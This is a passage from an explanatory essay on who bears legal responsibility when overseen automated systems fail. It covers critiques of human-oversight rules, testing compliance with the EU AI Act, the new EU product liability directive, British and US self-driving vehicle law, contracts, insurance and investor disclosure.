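Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a manufacturer that sells one unit in 2027 can keep selling identical units for years. Retraining can make a machine learning model behave very differently even if its structure and purpose stay the same. If regulators do not treat retraining as a significant change, an exempt system could change a great deal and remain exempt, but if they do, manufacturers have a reason to delay updates that would correct drift.

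### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, would be skeptical of a human oversight law even if it applied everywhere immediately. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

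He argues first that people cannot do what these policies expect. Someone who approves everything can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions. Discretion does not help much if people use it badly, and he cites research in which London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. "Meaningful" oversight usually requires that reviewers can override the system, understand it and weigh other evidence. He reads the research as showing that the first two rarely improve decisions and the third is very hard to achieve.

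His second argument is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a model that it would not trust to run on its own. When the model fails, the operator gets the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a wrong facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. But he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had far more influence than the detective over whether Detroit used it.

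Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind some of these rules. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computed risk score when sentencing, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes the sentence, and then it has to be reliable enough to justify the change.

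He proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and win public approval before it starts.

His argument about blame is convincing and applies to companies as well as governments, but his claim about human ability is too broad for industry. He wrote mainly about courts, police and welfare offices, where there is often no quick way to find out who was right. The Siemens workers with heat maps made fewer errors than the model, and the reviewers of default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes. His view on the burden of proof carries over best. A company that wants credit for human oversight should have to show that it works.

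### Whether a regulator could test oversight

On paper, the AI Act places its duties on organisations, which is one reply to Green's fear that the overseer will take the blame. The provider and the deployer can both be fined, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, while the overseer has no duty under Article 14. But a company could still meet its duties with a training certificate and a stop button, then blame the overseer for failing to press it.

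The reply therefore depends on whether regulators can tell real oversight from paperwork. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure how many errors they catch. The table groups its examples by these two methods.

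| What the overseer must be able to do | What a checklist would record | What a practical test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Know the system's limits | Completed a training course | Share of known failures noticed |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Received a warning about it | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
| Override an output | Has permission | Share of overrides that were right |
| Stop the system safely | Has a stop button | Time from fault to safe stop |

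Checklists are cheap, but they can confirm compliance without showing that anyone is safer. Tests provide real evidence but need specialists, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that until concrete standards exist, a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact.

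A basic test can be small. If an overseer catches all 29 planted errors, a regulator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind, because an overseer who catches 90% of such errors would catch all 29 only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the overseer misses one, the test would have to be extended to 46 errors to support the same conclusion. It is harder to choose planted errors that resemble real ones, and to keep overseers from being unusually careful because they know about the test.

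*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act makes providers mainly responsible for automation bias, and so does not properly address how a job's design and setting cause it. A provider can design a clearer screen, but the deployer sets the shifts, the targets and the number of cases per hour. A better screen would not have made Robodebt's staff review more carefully if their targets still rewarded volume.

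### Four ways to be held responsible

People hurt when oversight fails have to sue for compensation under other laws, because the AI Act does not provide it. Regulators and prosecutors may act separately.

| Route | What has to be shown | Who usually pays or is punished |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care and this caused harm | The careless person or, often, their employer |
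| Product defect | The product was defective and the defect caused harm | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or seller |
| Regulatory penalty | A company broke a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt | The company |
| Criminal charge | A person or company committed an offence, usually with intent, recklessness or serious carelessness | The individual, less often the company |

In negligence cases, the main dispute is usually about what reasonable care required. American courts sometimes use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost, *B*, was less than *P* × *L*, the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that reviewing camera footage of test drivers costs $2,000 per car each year and lowers the yearly chance of a fatal crash by one in 1,000. If the loss is $10 million, the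 review is worth $10,000 per car each year, so skipping it is negligent under this rule. The calculation is much the same as the factory's rule for sending a part to review, except that a court also counts other people's losses, which the factory may leave out.

Proving that the makers of a learned model were at fault is difficult, because the claimant has to find out who did what wrong inside a system that few outsiders can examine. The European Commission proposed a law to make this easier but withdrew it in 2025, leaving claims based on fault to each country's own law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In California, since January 2026, defendants who developed or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

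In civil cases, an employer normally pays for harm its staff negligently cause at work, but an overseer convicted of a crime personally bears the criminal record and any prison sentence. A conviction also usually requires a guilty state of mind, which Micallef Grimaud calls a hurdle when an AI system causes the act. A guilty state of mind is easier to find in a driver who watched television than in a company that made its decisions over many meetings, which helps explain why prosecutors charged Uber's operator and not Uber. Cruise did face a criminal charge, but for its false report and not for the woman's injuries.

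### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has made it much easier for injured people to claim under product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and the old rules still apply to older products. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

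The directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) goes through the changes article by article. Manufacturers can no longer defend themselves by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update, or from the lack of one needed for safety, while the product was under their control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a manufacturer keeps that control for as long as it can supply updates. If a faulty release like Waymo's of August 2025 injured someone in Europe, the company could not avoid liability by showing that the car had been safe when it went on the road.

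A court deciding whether a product is defective may also consider how it keeps learning after release, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). This matters for models that retrain themselves, but most of the models described so far change only when an engineer updates them.

Claimants also get help proving their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that the presumption also applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Article 14 of the AI Act could well count as such a rule. If so, a provider whose design made oversight impossible would have to prove that its product was not defective. A court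 may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The logs of what a model did may be deleted well before an injured person's time to sue runs out. People have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and usually at most ten years after the product went on sale. But the AI Act lets a deployer delete its logs after six months, and the manufacturer may never have had them.

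Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce its liability to a victim because a third party, such as an inattentive driver, contributed to the harm. The Florida jury behind the $243 million verdict made Tesla pay only a third of the compensation for the Key Largo crash. Under the directive, a bystander who proved a defect could recover all of their compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to seek the driver's share from him. This is the best answer in current law to Green's worry about blame, because blaming the driver doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the bystander. European awards are generally far smaller, however, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

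Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under it, and it does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a learned controller ruins a month's output of butadiene, the plant has to rely on its contract with the vendor or its own insurance.

Countries must also turn the directive into national law, and many were slow to do so. By June 2026 only Hungary had done it, and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

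Britain is considering a similar change. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products under Britain's strict liability rules. It expects to report in late 2027, so the law is unlikely to change before then.

### Britain moves responsibility off the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The vehicle must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives.

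While the system drives, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, they must do so within a set period, and when that period ends they are legally the driver again. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

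The Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. These offences would have covered Cruise's conduct had it happened in Britain under the Act. Companies may also commit an offence if their marketing is likely to confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

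A separate law from 2018 governs compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to wait while experts argue about the software.

This comes close to what Bainbridge would have wanted, since it does not ask people to watch a machine for hours and then blame them for looking away. The weak point is the handover, because a user who has been reading for an hour becomes responsible when the handover period ends, even if they have not yet understood the traffic. The safety of the handover therefore depends largely on how long the period is and how clear the alert is. The Act also does not help drivers like McGee, because a system that needs supervision cannot qualify as self-driving. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

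### Federal and California rules

The United States has no equivalent national scheme. Federal law sets standards for vehicles and their equipment, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA does not approve driving software before sale, but it can investigate afterwards, seek a recall and fine companies. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes. States decide who may drive and, for the most part, who is liable.

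In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV to test self-driving cars and another to offer them to the public, plus approval from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. Driverless test cars must have a link to a remote operator. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when an empty car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, they had nobody to ticket. The notice is not itself a fine, but it gives the DMV a record it can act on.

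| | Britain, once the 2024 Act fully applies | US federal law | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of driving software before public use | Yes | No | Yes, through permits |
| Who answers when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule | Authorised company or licensed operator | Left to the states | Manufacturer, by notice |
| Strongest response to danger | Suspend or withdraw authorisation | Recall | Suspend or withdraw permit |
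| Who answers for supervised driver assistance | Driver | Left to the states | Driver |

California's powers look stronger, since the DMV's suspension, not NHTSA's penalty, took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads. The federal recall system, however, covers the whole country, including states with almost no requirements of their own. Regulators would not have learned in advance under either system that Waymo's August 2025 release had changed how its cars behaved near school buses.

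### Contracts and insurance

Contracts between companies usually determine who pays when a model fails. Software vendors often limit their liability to the past year's fees. If a factory pays $100,000 a year for an inspection model and a batch of undetected cracks costs it $5 million, the vendor pays at most 2% of the loss under such a limit. The contract may also require the factory to have a person review every output. The vendor can use this clause as a defence, because nearly every undetected error is then also a failure of review. Before signing such a clause, a buyer should ask how many outputs a reviewer can check in an hour. These limits bind only the companies that agreed to them, and under the new EU directive a manufacturer cannot use one against an injured person.

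Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Generative systems produce text, images and similar content, so the exclusion should not normally apply to a camera that sorts castings, though the wording could be disputed. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. It is written for policies that cover directors and professional errors, and could leave a company uninsured against a claim like the one Zillow settled with its investors.

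Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one model can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. If an insurer covers 1,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, it expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million, so a bad year might cost $16 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and it fails for all of them or for none, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but one year in a hundred costs $1 billion.

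Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start, in effect insurance against drift. Before selling such a policy, the insurer has to test the model and agree with the customer on how to measure its decline. This requirement could do more for safety than the payout, because a company cannot buy the cover if it has never measured its model's accuracy.

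Lemonade, an American insurer, announced in January 2026 that it would charge about half its usual rate per mile when a Tesla drives with FSD on. The lower rate suggests Lemonade expects fewer or cheaper crashes on those miles. The rate is weak evidence about the software alone, because a person supervises it, drivers choose when to use it, and a new discount is also good advertising.

### What investors are told, and how markets and the public react

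Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks and may not mislead investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth does. A company that never mentions its pricing model may therefore be safer under that rule than one that praises the model but doesn't disclose that managers have been overriding it, which is roughly what Zillow's investors alleged the company did.

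Share prices can show what investors think a failure costs, but they need careful reading. Economists use an event study, which compares a share's actual return *R* with the return one would expect from the market's movement *R*ₘ:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ).

The constants *α* and *β* are estimated from the share's returns in the months before the event. If *α* is about zero and *β* is 1.5, the share would be expected to fall about 3% on a day when the market falls 2%. If it falls 10% instead, the abnormal return is about −7%. The method works best when only one piece of news comes out. When Zillow's shares fell in November 2021, investors were learning at the same time about the overpayments, the closure of the business and the loss of its planned growth, so most of the fall cannot be attributed to pricing errors alone. The method also cannot be used for the Uber crash that killed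 Elaine Herzberg, because Uber was not yet listed.

Surveys give a rough measure of public trust. In each of several surveys, the American Automobile Association asked about 1,000 adults whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Among drivers, 63% said yes in late 2017 and 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in California. With samples of that size, a ten-point change is very unlikely to be chance. However, the figure had been 78% in early 2017, before either crash, so the crashes may have reversed part of an earlier decline in fear. The surveys had no comparison group of people who had not heard the news, and they cannot separate the effects of the two crashes.

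A year later the figure was 71%. If the crashes caused the rise, much of the loss of trust lasted, and it affected every company in the field, including those whose cars had hit nobody. A company that cuts back on oversight keeps all the money it saves but bears only part of that loss.
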